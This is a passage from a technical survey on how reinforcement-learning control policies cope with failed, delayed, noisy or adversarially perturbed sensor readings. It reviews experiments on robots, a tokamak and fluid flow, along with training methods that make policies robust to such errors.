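A sensor that fails permanently removes the same information at every step. How much this matters depends on whether other sensors or past readings can supply that information. Mysore found in 2025 that training without the cart's position made little difference on CartPole, while training without the pole's angle or speed of rotation greatly reduced performance. When Mysore hid the velocities of both the cart and the pole in the 2026 study, a policy that received only the current observation scored 43 out of 500. A policy that also received the previous two observations scored 500, because successive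 positions reveal the velocities.

Redundant sensors offer similar protection. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a policy to control the plasma's shape in the DIII-D tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The policy uses 114 magnetic sensors. A random 30% of them stayed masked throughout each training episode, with their average reading in place of the real one. The policy received no information about which sensors were missing.

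The test masked the 33 sensors that were out of service on the real machine. Over 120 simulated shapes, the average error in the plasma boundary was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a policy trained with exactly those sensors missing. Masking only 10% in training gave an error of 5.4 cm. Masking 50% gave 3.9 cm, but the plasma lost its required configuration on some shapes.

The paper also reports an error of 4.0 cm on the same test for a policy trained without any masking, which weakens the apparent evidence for masking about as many sensors in training as will fail in use. With one training run per setting, the differences may be largely chance.

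The trial on the real tokamak may also have involved a persistent offset. In one plasma shot, the lower corner of the plasma boundary was 6.91 cm from its target, compared with 2.76 cm in an independent simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the raw magnetic readings may contain an offset that the conventional control software already corrects. In the first phase of another shot, with a slightly different target, the errors were 2.80 cm on the machine and 2.50 cm in the simulator, so an offset would have to affect some plasma shapes much more than others.

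A policy trained with randomly masked inputs may get too little practice without its most important sensor. *ADMISSABLE* (Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary that removes the single input whose loss lowers the return most, for a whole episode. The policy receives a zero in place of the missing input and a flag marking it as missing.

Their training method starts by removing inputs at random with equal probability. Every 5,000 steps, it measures the return without each input in turn, then more often removes the inputs whose loss lowers the return most. With the settings used, if the return without one input is a tenth of the return without another, the first is removed ten times as often. On three simulated walking robots trained with SAC, this gave better worst-case returns than removing inputs uniformly.

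The adversarial method's advantage over uniform training was largest for Ant, a four-legged robot with 105 inputs, where uniform training left at least one input whose loss was catastrophic. Uniform training removes each input in fewer than 1% of Ant's episodes, and an average over all inputs would hide a failure caused by losing just one. The adversarial method must run at least 105 test episodes before each update, and this number would grow quickly if several sensors could fail together.

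### Late readings

Because the error in a late reading depends on the robot's own movement, delay can destabilize a linear loop, which noise that is independent of the state cannot do. If the balancing robot's readings arrive one step late, its lean follows

x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) − k·x(t−1)

With a delay of one step, the robot is stable only if the response k is between 0.1 and 1, whereas without delay the upper limit is 2.1. Setting k = 1.1, which brings the robot upright in a single step without delay, produces swings that grow by about 5% per step. With a delay of five steps the upper limit falls to about 0.24, and with ten steps no value of k keeps the robot stable.

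Prediction removes this limit. The controller can start from the late reading, add the effects of the actions taken since, and respond to the predicted current lean. With an exact model, every k that was stable without delay is stable again. The prediction still multiplies any reading error by 1.1 for each step of delay.

Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, apply this idea to Dreamer. Each camera image arrives after a random delay, so images can arrive out of order. When an old image arrives, the method returns to the time of that image, corrects its estimate there, and uses the world model to predict forward to the present. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, they compared prediction with using the latest available image:

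| Task | Latest image, delay 0–5 steps | Prediction, delay 0–5 steps | Latest image, delay about 20 steps | Prediction, delay about 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Press a button | 99% | 90% | 12% | 91% |
| Slide a plate | 69% | 97% | 5% | 45% |

The latest image was usually good enough when delays were short. With delays of about 20 steps in a 50-step episode, prediction was far better on every task except closing the drawer. The researchers also tried stopping the robot until a new image arrived, but even with short delays, this succeeded only on the drawer task and in 5% of attempts to reach a point.

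Prediction was not always the best method on simulated walkers and runners. With delays of up to 20 steps, its return on HalfCheetah was 2,959, compared with 4,243 for an earlier method designed for delayed observations. On Humanoid, prediction had the higher return, 856 to 546. Karamzade and colleagues note that errors in the world model can accumulate with each predicted step, so longer delays require a more accurate model.

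If the robot receives its actions over a network, each action's arrival time is also unknown in advance. In Wikman, Proutiere and Broman's *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2026), the policy sends a table of actions instead of a single one. Each row contains the actions to use if the table arrives after a particular delay. When the table arrives, the robot selects the matching row and works through it until a newer table replaces it. To predict the state in which each action will take effect, the method assumes that earlier tables had the same delay.

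That assumption works well when delays change slowly. Wikman and colleagues recorded delays on a university library's WiFi network and replayed them in simulated tasks. On HalfCheetah, their method, ACDA, had a return of 8,369, compared with 4,159 for the next best method, which treated every delay as the worst possible one, and 3,325 for SAC with no special treatment of delay. When they let the competing methods assume shorter delays, ACDA was still the best in 15 of 25 comparisons across all the tasks and delay patterns.

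## Measured losses: single-step error and whole-episode results

Random noise cut the return of HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, by 84%. The return alone is not enough to tell whether errors grew or many separate bad actions added up. Determining that would require a more careful experiment.

### How to detect compounding

The most direct way to check whether errors accumulate is to compare an open-loop test with a closed-loop run of the same policy under the same noise. The open-loop test measures how far an observation error shifts a single action. If the closed-loop effect is larger than one such shift would produce, earlier errors must be contributing.

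Another check compares the effect of one disturbed reading with that of noise at every step. In the balancing robot, the latest reading error alone gives the lean a standard deviation of kσ, and anything beyond that comes from earlier errors. At k = 1.1, earlier errors add nothing. At k = 0.3, they raise the standard deviation from 0.30σ to 0.50σ. At k = 0.05, the standard deviation after 100 steps is 20.5σ instead of 0.05σ, about 400 times as much.

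Varying the episode length also helps distinguish separate mistakes from growing deviations. Separate mistakes reduce the return by the same amount per step whatever the episode's length, whereas growing deviations reduce the reward more at later steps. A policy that falls once and can't recover also loses reward at later steps, so the experimenter should record the deviation itself as well as the return.

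Mysore's experiments with correlated noise could not separate the effect of the correlation from that of the extra noise. To avoid this, experiments that vary how often noise occurs or how long each error lasts should keep the noise power (the average squared error per step) fixed. For the balancing robot, errors of size σ at every step produce the same variance in the lean as errors of size 10σ at a random 1% of steps. If a walking robot fell more often under the rare large errors, the amount of noise could not explain the difference.

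*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) measured open-loop and closed-loop responses in the same policies. *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (Paris, Beneddine and Dandois, 2020) compared action errors with the final result and followed that result over time. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replayed identical starts before switching the noise on. This isolates the effect of the noise, but not the effect of a single noisy reading, because the noise then stays on. Gu and colleagues varied how often noise occurs without holding its power fixed. Young and Pugeault measured both the growth of one tiny disturbance and the return under continual noise, but they applied the single disturbance to the true state. None of these studies ran one task at several lengths under the same noise.

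### A small open-loop error that accumulates

Malili trained simulated robot arms by imitation on two tasks from robomimic, a standard collection of manipulation tasks. In Square the arm fits a nut onto a peg, and in Can it picks up a can and places it elsewhere. Each task had 200 human demonstrations. Malili added independent random errors to the object's recorded position but left the recorded actions and the robot's own position exact. The networks were either diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random numbers, or plain multilayer networks (MLPs). Both types output 16 actions at a time, and the arm carried out eight before the next reading.

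These networks learn to discount the noisy reading, because they have another clue to where the object is. In the demonstrations, a person who could see the object was steering the robot's hand toward it, so the hand's position also indicates where the object is. Malili calls this clue a proprioceptive anchor, after proprioception, the sense of one's own position. Let m be the best guess from the robot's own state, V the variance of that guess's error, Y the reading and s² the variance of the reading's error. The best combination is

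estimate = m + α·(Y − m), where α = V/(V + s²)

α is the share of a reading error that gets into the estimate. If the anchor is typically off by 6.5 mm and the reading by 12 mm, α is 0.23, so a reading error of 10 mm shifts the estimate by 2.3 mm.

Malili measured α with an open-loop test, shifting the object's position by 5 mm in either direction at states recorded early in the demonstrations. α is the resulting change in the policy's action divided by the change for a policy trained on exact readings.

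The demonstrations alone do not give the right value of V. Standard statistical models estimated the anchor's error on Square at about 30 mm, but the diffusion policies acted as though it were 6.5 mm and the MLPs as though it were about 15 mm. With fewer demonstrations, the MLPs relied on the anchor even more. Malili suggests that a network with little data fits its training examples more closely than new ones, and so relies on the anchor too much.

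Malili therefore calculated V from policies trained with 12 mm errors, then used it to predict α at other noise levels before training policies at those levels. The ten predictions covered both tasks and both types of network. Their average error was 0.025, compared with 0.37 when V came from a model of the demonstrations.

A policy could also give readings too little weight, acting as though they were noisier than they are and favouring the average object position. Given exact readings, such a policy would underestimate the object's distance from the average by 37% to 75%. The measured underestimate was 0.3% to 5.2%, which rules this explanation out.

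For the closed-loop test, Malili gave the object's position a persistent offset of 10 mm and recorded where the hand was when the gripper first closed. If the open-loop result carried over, a policy with α = 0.25 would miss by about 2.5 mm. Fifteen policies were competent enough, and had an α far enough below 1, for a fair test, and all of them shifted their aim by more than α predicts. Malili counted a policy as following the offset fully if its shift was at least 80% of the offset and more than halfway from α to 1. Eight policies met this criterion, and the other seven fell between α's prediction and full following.

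The anchor fails in closed loop because the policy now drives the hand, so the hand's position reflects the policy's own earlier estimates instead of where a person saw the object. Suppose α = 0.25, the anchor starts out correct, and the hand moves to each new estimate before the next reading. The first estimate is off by 2.5 mm. At the next reading the anchor is therefore off by 2.5 mm too, and the new estimate moves a quarter of the remaining distance to the false position, so it is off by 4.4 mm. The error is 7.6 mm after five readings and 9.4 mm after ten. It keeps growing toward the offset but never exceeds it.

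Real policies need not follow this simple rule, but Malili makes a more general argument. Until the gripper touches something, an object whose reading is 10 mm too far left gives the policy the same inputs as an object that really is 10 mm further left. A policy that reliably reaches objects will therefore go to the wrong place.

A further test supports this for the MLPs. Moving the real object by 10 mm shifted their aim by almost the same amount as the false reading did, with a correlation of 0.94 across 16 policies. Three MLPs that only partly followed the false reading also followed the real object only 60% to 81% of the way, so they were responding weakly to any change in position and had no specific protection against false readings. Malili did not run this test on the diffusion policies, so the four that partly followed the false reading may have had some real protection.

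Discounting the readings also went with lower success when the readings were perfect, most clearly for the diffusion policies on Can:

| Errors in training | α predicted | α measured | Success with perfect readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 (by definition) | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.54 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.36 | 0.35 | 75.8% |
| 12 mm | used to find V | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.13 | 0.14 | 37.5% |
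| 24 mm | 0.08 | 0.09 | 22% |

Malili used the measured α to predict the success rates at 9 mm and 18 mm before running those policies, and the predictions were within three percentage points. But the amount of training noise predicted the success rates equally well, so the experiment does not show that a low α caused the failures.

The evidence comes from simulation with artificial noise and only two training runs per setting. Malili had preregistered a stronger prediction, that every policy would follow the offset fully. Only eight of 15 did, so Malili counts the result as mixed.

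The mechanism may also be weaker in reinforcement learning. A policy trained by trial and error on noisy readings learns from states that its own actions produced, so it may be less likely to treat its hand's position as independent evidence. But the argument about a displaced object applies to any policy that cannot detect the offset, however it was trained.

### Noise that begins partway through

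Zhang and colleagues tested 14 robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. These policies learned mainly from demonstrations and other recorded data. Each of the benchmark's 8,000 cases runs twice in simulation, first without any disturbance. The second run starts from the same state and replays the same actions until the gripper comes near the object. Then one thing changes and stays changed until the run ends.

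The change in 1,000 of the cases is sensor noise, which corrupts the camera images and hides part of the view. This noise lowered the success rate by between 17.3 and 67.9 percentage points, with a median of 27. The rate for one policy, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. Changing the lighting never lowered the success rate by more than 7.6 points, and slightly raised it for some policies.

Because the starts are identical, luck earlier in the episode cannot explain the result. It still does not show that errors grew, since the images stay corrupted and the policy may keep making separate mistakes.

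Another of the changes shifts the camera. For three of the policies, Zhang and colleagues compared a camera that was already shifted at the start with one that shifted partway through:

| Policy | Success, normal camera | Shifted from the start | Shifted partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

π0.5 lost 28.2 points when the camera was wrong throughout and 24.2 when it was wrong only after the approach. Most of the loss therefore did not require wrong readings during the approach. If harm built up steadily with each wrong reading, the earlier shift should have caused a much larger loss. One possible reason is that the grasp needs more accuracy than the approach.

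X-VLA often failed earlier. It solved 106 cases with a normal camera and with the later camera shift, but failed them with the earlier shift. In 74 of these, the earlier shift kept the gripper from ever coming within 18 cm of its target.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of exposure time, because the two runs also differ in the states the robot visits and in how much time remains after the shift. In 84 cases across the three policies, the robot succeeded when the camera was shifted from the start but failed when the shift came partway through. The effect of the noise can therefore depend on the robot's state when the noise begins, as well as on how long the noise lasts.

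The policies did not consistently lose more on longer tasks. Across all eight kinds of change, MolmoAct2 lost an average of 16.0 points on LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, and 9.6 on the shorter LIBERO-Object tasks. Light-WAM lost an average of 12.1 points on LIBERO-10 but 25.3 on the shorter LIBERO-Spatial tasks. These sets differ in more than length, and some of the changes move objects instead of disturbing the readings, so this is only weak evidence about how noise accumulates.

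Zhang and colleagues also tried repairing the images. In 300 of the sensor-noise cases, a filter checked each image and, if it looked damaged, filled in missing areas and removed noise before passing it to X-VLA. The filter received no information about when the noise began.

| Treatment | Success without noise | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Repair every image | 68.3% | 47.3% |
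| Repair damaged images only | 67.0% | 47.7% |

Selective repair turned 33 failures under noise into successes and 12 successes into failures. It closed about a quarter of the gap between the noisy and noise-free runs. The trial included no comparison of the repaired images with clean ones, so the remaining loss could come from imperfect repair or from the positions the robot had reached by acting on imperfectly repaired images.

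### What the benchmarks measure

Robust-Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, adds Gaussian or uniform random numbers to the state before the policy receives it. The noise can be present during both training and testing, or during testing only.

Gu and colleagues tested PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah with observation noise of standard deviation 0.10 and 0.15. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially for policies trained without it. Unfamiliar inputs therefore probably cause part of the loss, though training with noise also lets a policy learn to move more cautiously.

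Another experiment used a large language model to choose false readings for the four-legged Ant, controlled by PPO. False readings every 100 steps did more damage than false readings every 500 steps. Accumulating errors would produce this result, but so would errors that don't accumulate, because the first schedule contains five times as many disturbances. The language model's readings also did more damage than random noise drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8. That noise averages 0.5, so it is largely a persistent offset, and the comparison is weak evidence about noise centered on zero.

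*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a much larger set of algorithms, 17 designed for robustness and six standard ones. In its largest test, the robust methods did better on average across 220 conditions. Those conditions change the physics, weaken the motors or interfere with the actions, but none includes observation noise.

Observation noise appears in a separate set of tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It takes five forms:

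- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10.
- Uniform noise between −0.10 and 0.10.
- Gaussian noise scaled to 10% of each variable's normal spread.
- Worst-case noise of up to 0.02, chosen to change the policy's action as much as possible.
- The same kind of worst-case noise with a limit of 0.05.

The scaled version matters because an error of 0.10 may be large for a joint angle in radians but small for a joint's speed. The uniform noise has only a third of the variance of the Gaussian noise. The software can also generate a persistent offset, but the Hopper tests do not include one.

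Among the algorithms that learn by interacting with the simulator, ATLA-SA-PPO did best under both observation noise and action noise. It trains against an opponent that alters the observations, penalizes large changes in the policy's actions, and gives the policy a memory of 100 steps. But Chen and colleagues trained it for about five million steps, compared with two million for ordinary PPO, so its lead may come partly from the extra training. They kept this difference because the method's original evaluation had it too.

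DR-SAC, a version of SAC that trains under varied physics, performed best when signals arrived late. Late readings are also a form of observation noise, so no single algorithm was best against every form of it. Among the methods that learn from fixed recordings, the best one depended on the kind of disturbance.

The size of a disturbance was a poor guide to how much it reduced performance. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 to put a battery into a computer mouse, then altered the model's camera images in simulation. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. Altering the brightness changed the same images about seven times as much but barely affected performance.

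The two benchmarks' rankings are not comparable. Gu and colleagues compared robust algorithms only when the environment itself changed. In one task, the distance to a door and the height of its handle varied together, and an algorithm called RSC was steadier than ATLA, a relative of ATLA-SA. This does not contradict ATLA-SA-PPO's lead, which was under sensor noise.

### When the loop corrects its own errors

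Paris and colleagues found a case in which large action errors did little harm. They trained a policy with a variant of PPO to reduce the drag on a cylinder in a simulated two-dimensional flow. Without control, the flow sheds vortices from alternate sides of the cylinder, which increases the drag. The policy received pressure readings from 12 sensors behind the cylinder and controlled two small jets on the cylinder's surface. It had no memory and was trained without noise.

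With perfect readings, the policy reduced drag by 18.4%, about as much as removing the vortices completely would. Paris and colleagues then added a new random error to the readings at every decision. They scaled it to the average pressure, which is much larger than the pressure changes that the policy has to detect. The table compares the standard deviation of the noise with the range over which the noise-free signals varied:

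| Noise, as a share of average pressure | Reading noise relative to normal variation | Action error relative to normal variation | Drag reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.4% |
| 0.05 | about 3 times | about 6 times | 18.1% |
| 0.1 | about 6 times | about 11 times | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | about 25 times | about 25 times | 14.2% |
| 1 | about 50 times | about 33 times | 13.1% |

At a noise level of 0.1, the action errors were about 11 times as large as the normal variation in the actions, yet the policy kept 97% of its benefit. An open-loop test would have suggested that this policy was useless. In Malili's experiment, such a test made the policy look better than it was, because a small action error led to a large miss.

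The ratios look extreme partly because the policy had already calmed the flow. When the vortices are nearly gone, the pressure hardly varies and the jets need only small adjustments, so even a modest error is many times larger than the normal signal.

Paris and colleagues conclude that the errors did not accumulate, because the policy could correct each wrong action at later steps. They add that the independence of the errors may have helped, and their analysis of the flow suggests how. Near its calm state, the flow responds strongly only to slow disturbances, with frequencies below about 0.15 in units of flow speed divided by cylinder diameter. The policy acts every 0.25 time units, so independent errors spread their power roughly evenly over frequencies up to 2. Only about 8% of that power is at frequencies that affect the flow much. The policy also makes about 22 decisions in the time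 the uncontrolled flow takes to complete one cycle of vortices, so it has many chances to correct a bad one.

This is strong evidence that a neural-network policy can keep errors from accumulating even in an unstable system, since the calm flow does not last without control and the policy could not have succeeded by doing nothing. The same reasoning suggests that slowly varying noise would do more harm, because more of its power would lie at the frequencies the flow responds to. Paris and colleagues did not test slow noise or a persistent offset.

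More recent experiments include similar cases. In Malili's study, diffusion policies trained on the Can task with 9 mm errors succeeded 75.8% of the time with perfect readings and 73.3% with independent errors of 12 mm. For policies trained with 18 mm errors, the success rate rose from 37.5% to 45.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the box-pushing experiment by Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues, independent errors barely changed the success rate, while offsets of the same size lowered it by about 15 percentage points.

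HiMem-WAM's unchanged success rate after the camera shift is less clearly a case of this kind. The error there was persistent, so it could not average out. The policy may have recognized the scene from the new angle and chosen the right actions, leaving the loop little to correct. The shift did change individual outcomes, but the 66 successes it turned into failures were offset by 67 failures it turned into successes.

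In the flow, can and box tasks, the errors changed from one reading to the next, and the controller could usually correct a wrong action before it did lasting damage. For example, a jet that briefly blows too hard does not destroy the calm flow, and an arm reaching for a can still has time to adjust if it drifts a few millimetres.

HalfCheetah's results show that independent errors can cause a large loss even when a fall does not end the episode. Its policy was trained without noise, but so was the flow-control policy, so that alone does not explain the difference. The runner may have too little time to correct one bad push before the next, or noisy actions may slow it down at every step without any error growing. Measuring how the runner's deviation changes after a single wrong reading would help distinguish these explanations.

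## Training policies to withstand noise

The HalfCheetah policy that lost 84% of its return under random noise had trained with perfect readings. The simplest remedy is to add noise to the readings during training. Other methods make the policy react less sharply to its readings, or prepare it for the most harmful errors an opponent could choose. Each of these methods can reduce the policy's return when the readings are accurate.

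### Random noise during training

Adding random noise to the policy's observations during training requires no new algorithm. The reward still depends on the true state, but the noise changes which policy earns the most reward.

Suppose that random pushes with standard deviation σ act on the balancing robot, and that training minimizes its average squared lean. With perfect readings, the best response is k = 1.1, which cancels each push one step later. With noisy readings, a weaker response is better. The table gives the standard deviation of the lean, except in the last column, which gives the extra displacement that an offset would cause:

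| Reading errors in training | k learned | Perfect readings | Random errors of size σ | Constant offset of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.00σ | 1.49σ | 1.10σ |
| σ | 0.70 | 1.09σ | 1.33σ | 1.17σ |
| 3σ | 0.38 | 1.44σ | 1.54σ | 1.36σ |

Compared with training without noise, training with the right amount makes the robot more cautious. It leans about 10% less when its readings are noisy and 9% more when they are not. Training with errors three times too large is worse than training with none, even when the readings are noisy. Both noise-trained robots are also more vulnerable to a constant offset in the readings, because their training did not include one.

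A policy with memory can also learn to average its readings, which helps against jitter but not against an offset. Training with offsets may not be enough if the offsets are too small, as happened with the box-pushing policy of Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues.

Training with noise can reduce performance on perfect readings by much more than 9%. In Malili's imitation experiment, training with 12 mm errors lowered success on the Can task with exact readings from 100% to 65%.

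### Penalizing changes in action

Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the data. Their SA regularizer adds a penalty to limit D, the change in action probabilities that determines their bound for the SA-MDP.

For PPO with a single motor command, it works as follows. In state s, the policy outputs an average command μ(s) and adds Gaussian randomness with variance v. For each state in a batch of experience, the method looks for the permitted reading ŝ that moves the average command the most. It then adds this penalty to the usual PPO loss:

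w · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / (2v)

The weight w sets how much return the designer will give up for smoothness. If v is 0.25 and the worst reading moves the command by 0.1, the term for that state is 0.02, so D is at most 0.1 there.

Finding the worst reading is the difficult part. An ordinary gradient search cannot start from the true reading, because both the change in action and its slope are zero there. One version of the method adds random steps so that the search can move away from that point, but it may still miss the worst reading. The other version uses convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with linear upper and lower limits and passes the whole range of permitted readings through at once. This gives an upper bound on the change in action, so lowering the bound limits how large the change can be.

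For DQN, the penalty applies when a permitted reading lets another action's estimated return catch up with that of the original choice.

The table shows results for PPO on three simulated walking robots, using the random-step search. The strongest attack is the most damaging of five ways of choosing false readings.

| Robot and noise limit | Method | No noise | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
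| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | SA-PPO | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random noise of this size hardly affected even ordinary PPO, but deliberately chosen errors within the same limits cut its return by about 80%. The regularizer therefore mainly protected against chosen errors, and in these tests it did not reduce return when the readings were clean.

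Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested the same regularizer more harshly in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, attacking each of their policies with 2,328 separately trained opponents. Their best SA-PPO policy for Walker2d scored 6,129 with clean readings but only 401 under the strongest attack, at the same noise limit of 0.05. The two studies trained different policies, so the difference between their results does not reflect the strength of the attacks alone, but it does show that the protection is less dependable than the 2020 figures suggest.

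### Limiting the network itself

A penalty only encourages smoothness, but SortRL, introduced by Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, builds a limit into the network. It gives each possible action a score, and no score can change by more than the largest change in any single input. Each unit of the network adds constants to its inputs, takes the absolute values, sorts them by size and adds them up using fixed weights that total at most one. None of these steps can increase the largest difference between two sets of inputs.

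This makes the effect of an error easy to bound. If every input is off by at most ε, the best action's score can fall by at most ε and any other score can rise by at most ε. The policy therefore keeps its choice if the best action leads by more than 2ε.

SortRL networks are hard to train by trial and error, so Nie and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy and recorded its actions in up to 100,000 states. The SortRL network then learned to copy these actions while widening the lead of the best one. The table compares the results on Atari games, where the noise limit is a fraction of the full brightness range:

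| Game | Method | No noise | Attack, 1/255 | Attack, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 |
| Freeway | SortRL | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 |
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −20 |
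| Pong | SortRL | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues had trained SA-DQN, which is DQN with the SA regularizer, to withstand observation changes of up to 1/255. It worked well at that level but failed on RoadRunner and Pong at 5/255. SortRL kept nearly all its return at both levels. On two simpler control tasks with clean readings, SortRL's return was slightly lower than that of the policy it had copied.

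If the best action leads by more than 2ε at every step of an episode, noise changes no actions and errors do not accumulate. But the lead shrinks to zero wherever the policy switches from one action to another, so a robot that passes close to such a boundary is still vulnerable there. SortRL also works only with discrete actions. When a policy outputs continuous motor commands, some of the error always carries over into them.

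### Smooth actions and stable loops

Limiting the policy's reaction does not by itself stop errors from growing once they get through. In the balancing robot, lowering k from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces the effect of each new error but makes the loop enlarge deviations instead of shrinking them.

The same is true in many dimensions. The less the policy reacts, the more the environment determines whether a deviation grows or shrinks, and a walking robot falls over if its policy doesn't react. Training on the return normally guards against this, because a policy that lets the robot fall gets a low return, but a deviation that grows slowly may not show up in short training episodes.

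CMR, the method of Zeng and colleagues for humanoid robots, aims for contraction directly. An encoder network φ turns the current and past readings into a compressed summary, which the policy receives as an extra input. Training compares pairs of situations s and s′ and penalizes the encoder by

[‖φ(s₊) − φ(s′₊)‖² − κ²·‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²]₊

where s₊ and s′₊ are the situations one step later, and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. With their setting of κ = 0.1, the penalty is zero only if the two summaries become ten times closer at each step. An encoder could satisfy this by giving every situation the same summary, so a second term rewards it for keeping different situations distinguishable.

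Zeng and colleagues prove that if the summaries contract, the reward lost per step is at most proportional to η/(1−κ), where η is the average difference between the policy's actions and the best ones. This limit does not grow over time. They also state it for the total return, but that is correct only with discounting, because without discounting a constant loss per step adds up in proportion to the length of the task.

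The proof also assumes that the reward is a smooth function of the summary. If the encoder omits something that matters, such as a slow sideways lean, the summaries can converge while the robots' physical states diverge. This is a real possibility with a target of a tenfold reduction, because a physical lean can hardly shrink that much in one decision.

Zeng and colleagues compared CMR with three other methods on uneven ground in simulation. These included HIM, which also learns a summary of the situation, and LCP, which penalizes the policy's sensitivity to its input. The team trained all the policies with noise on the height map of the ground but not on the joint sensors.

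| Method | Distance, twice the training noise on the map | Distance, slight noise on all sensors |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| HIM | 2.3 m | 1.3 m |
| LCP | 5.8 m | 4.9 m |
| CMR | 7.0 m | 7.2 m |

CMR's lead over LCP fits the argument that limiting sensitivity is not enough, but the study reports no distances without noise, so part of the lead may come from walking better regardless of noise. The slight noise shifted joint angles by no more than about 0.0005 radians, a twentieth of the error commonly added when training legged robots. Even under this noise, PPO covered only 20 centimetres, so it probably could not walk well on this ground with perfect readings either.

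### Rewarding regular behaviour

Other methods limit how much information from the readings gets into the actions. A walking gait repeats itself, so a policy could in principle produce most of it without reacting to every reading.

*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) introduces LZ-SAC, which gives SAC a bonus for actions that a standard file-compression program can store in few extra bits, given the actions before them. A related method, SPAC, instead uses a neural network that learns to predict the next action. SPAC's policies sometimes held a motor's output constant for a whole episode.

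Saanum and colleagues tested the policies on seven simulated tasks, with random noise that had a standard deviation of up to 0.5. LZ-SAC had the highest average return at every noise level, but it also had the highest without noise. Under noise, its return fell to 28% of its clean value, compared with 30% for ordinary SAC, so its advantage over SAC came from performing better in general. SPAC lost a smaller share of its return, but its return without noise was lower, at about three quarters of LZ-SAC's on several running and walking tasks.

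Regular actions do not guarantee regular states, because a constant motor command compresses perfectly even while the robot drifts off course. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewards regularity in the states as well. Total correlation measures how much shorter a description of a whole run becomes when it uses the connections between steps instead of describing each step separately. In practice, one network predicts the next summary of the state and another predicts the next action, both from the history so far, and the policy receives a bonus when these predictions are good. In simulated robot tasks, policies trained this way moved more periodically than those trained with LZ-SAC and withstood observation noise better.

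The bonus for randomness that SAC uses, and PPO can include, may also help. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained PPO policies to control chaotic systems, with ten policies at each of five strengths of this bonus. They compared how well the policies controlled each system with and without Gaussian noise on the readings, and found that policies trained with the bonus were more robust. One plausible reason is that a policy whose actions are partly random has to learn to recover from wrong actions.

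All these methods favour policies that rely less on feedback, so they have the same limit as smoothing. The balancing robot needs feedback because no fixed pattern of pushes, however regular, can keep it upright.

### Preparing for a whole episode of errors

The SA regularizer treats every change in action the same, although a wrong action near a cliff does far more harm than one on open ground. Worst-case training accounts for the later consequences of an action.

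The direct approach is to attack the policy while it learns. This failed badly with PPO in the 2020 experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. When they attacked half of the training steps, Hopper's return with clean readings fell from 3,168 to 174, and Walker2d's fell from 4,620 to −11. The attacks probably disrupted learning before the policy had mastered the task.

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries, 2021) trains the opponent too. For a fixed policy, choosing false readings is a reinforcement learning problem in which the opponent's action is the reading it shows and its reward is the policy's loss. ATLA alternates between training the opponent and training the policy. The opponent learns to plan ahead, for instance by steering the robot toward a place where a later error will make it fall. Training the opponent requires extra experience in the simulator, and the alternating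 training can be unstable. The policy also learns only from the opponents it has trained against.

WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), from 2022, estimates a policy's worst-case return without training an opponent. It uses limits on the network's outputs to find which actions a false reading could cause, then assumes the policy takes the worst of these at every later step. The policy learns to prefer actions whose worst-case return is high.

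Andam and colleagues show how these methods fit together. Let the advantage A(s, a) be how much better an action is than the policy's average choice, assuming accurate readings afterwards. They prove that

loss ≤ −E[A(s, a′)]/(1−γ) + 2γ·max|A|/(1−γ)² · E[D(s)]

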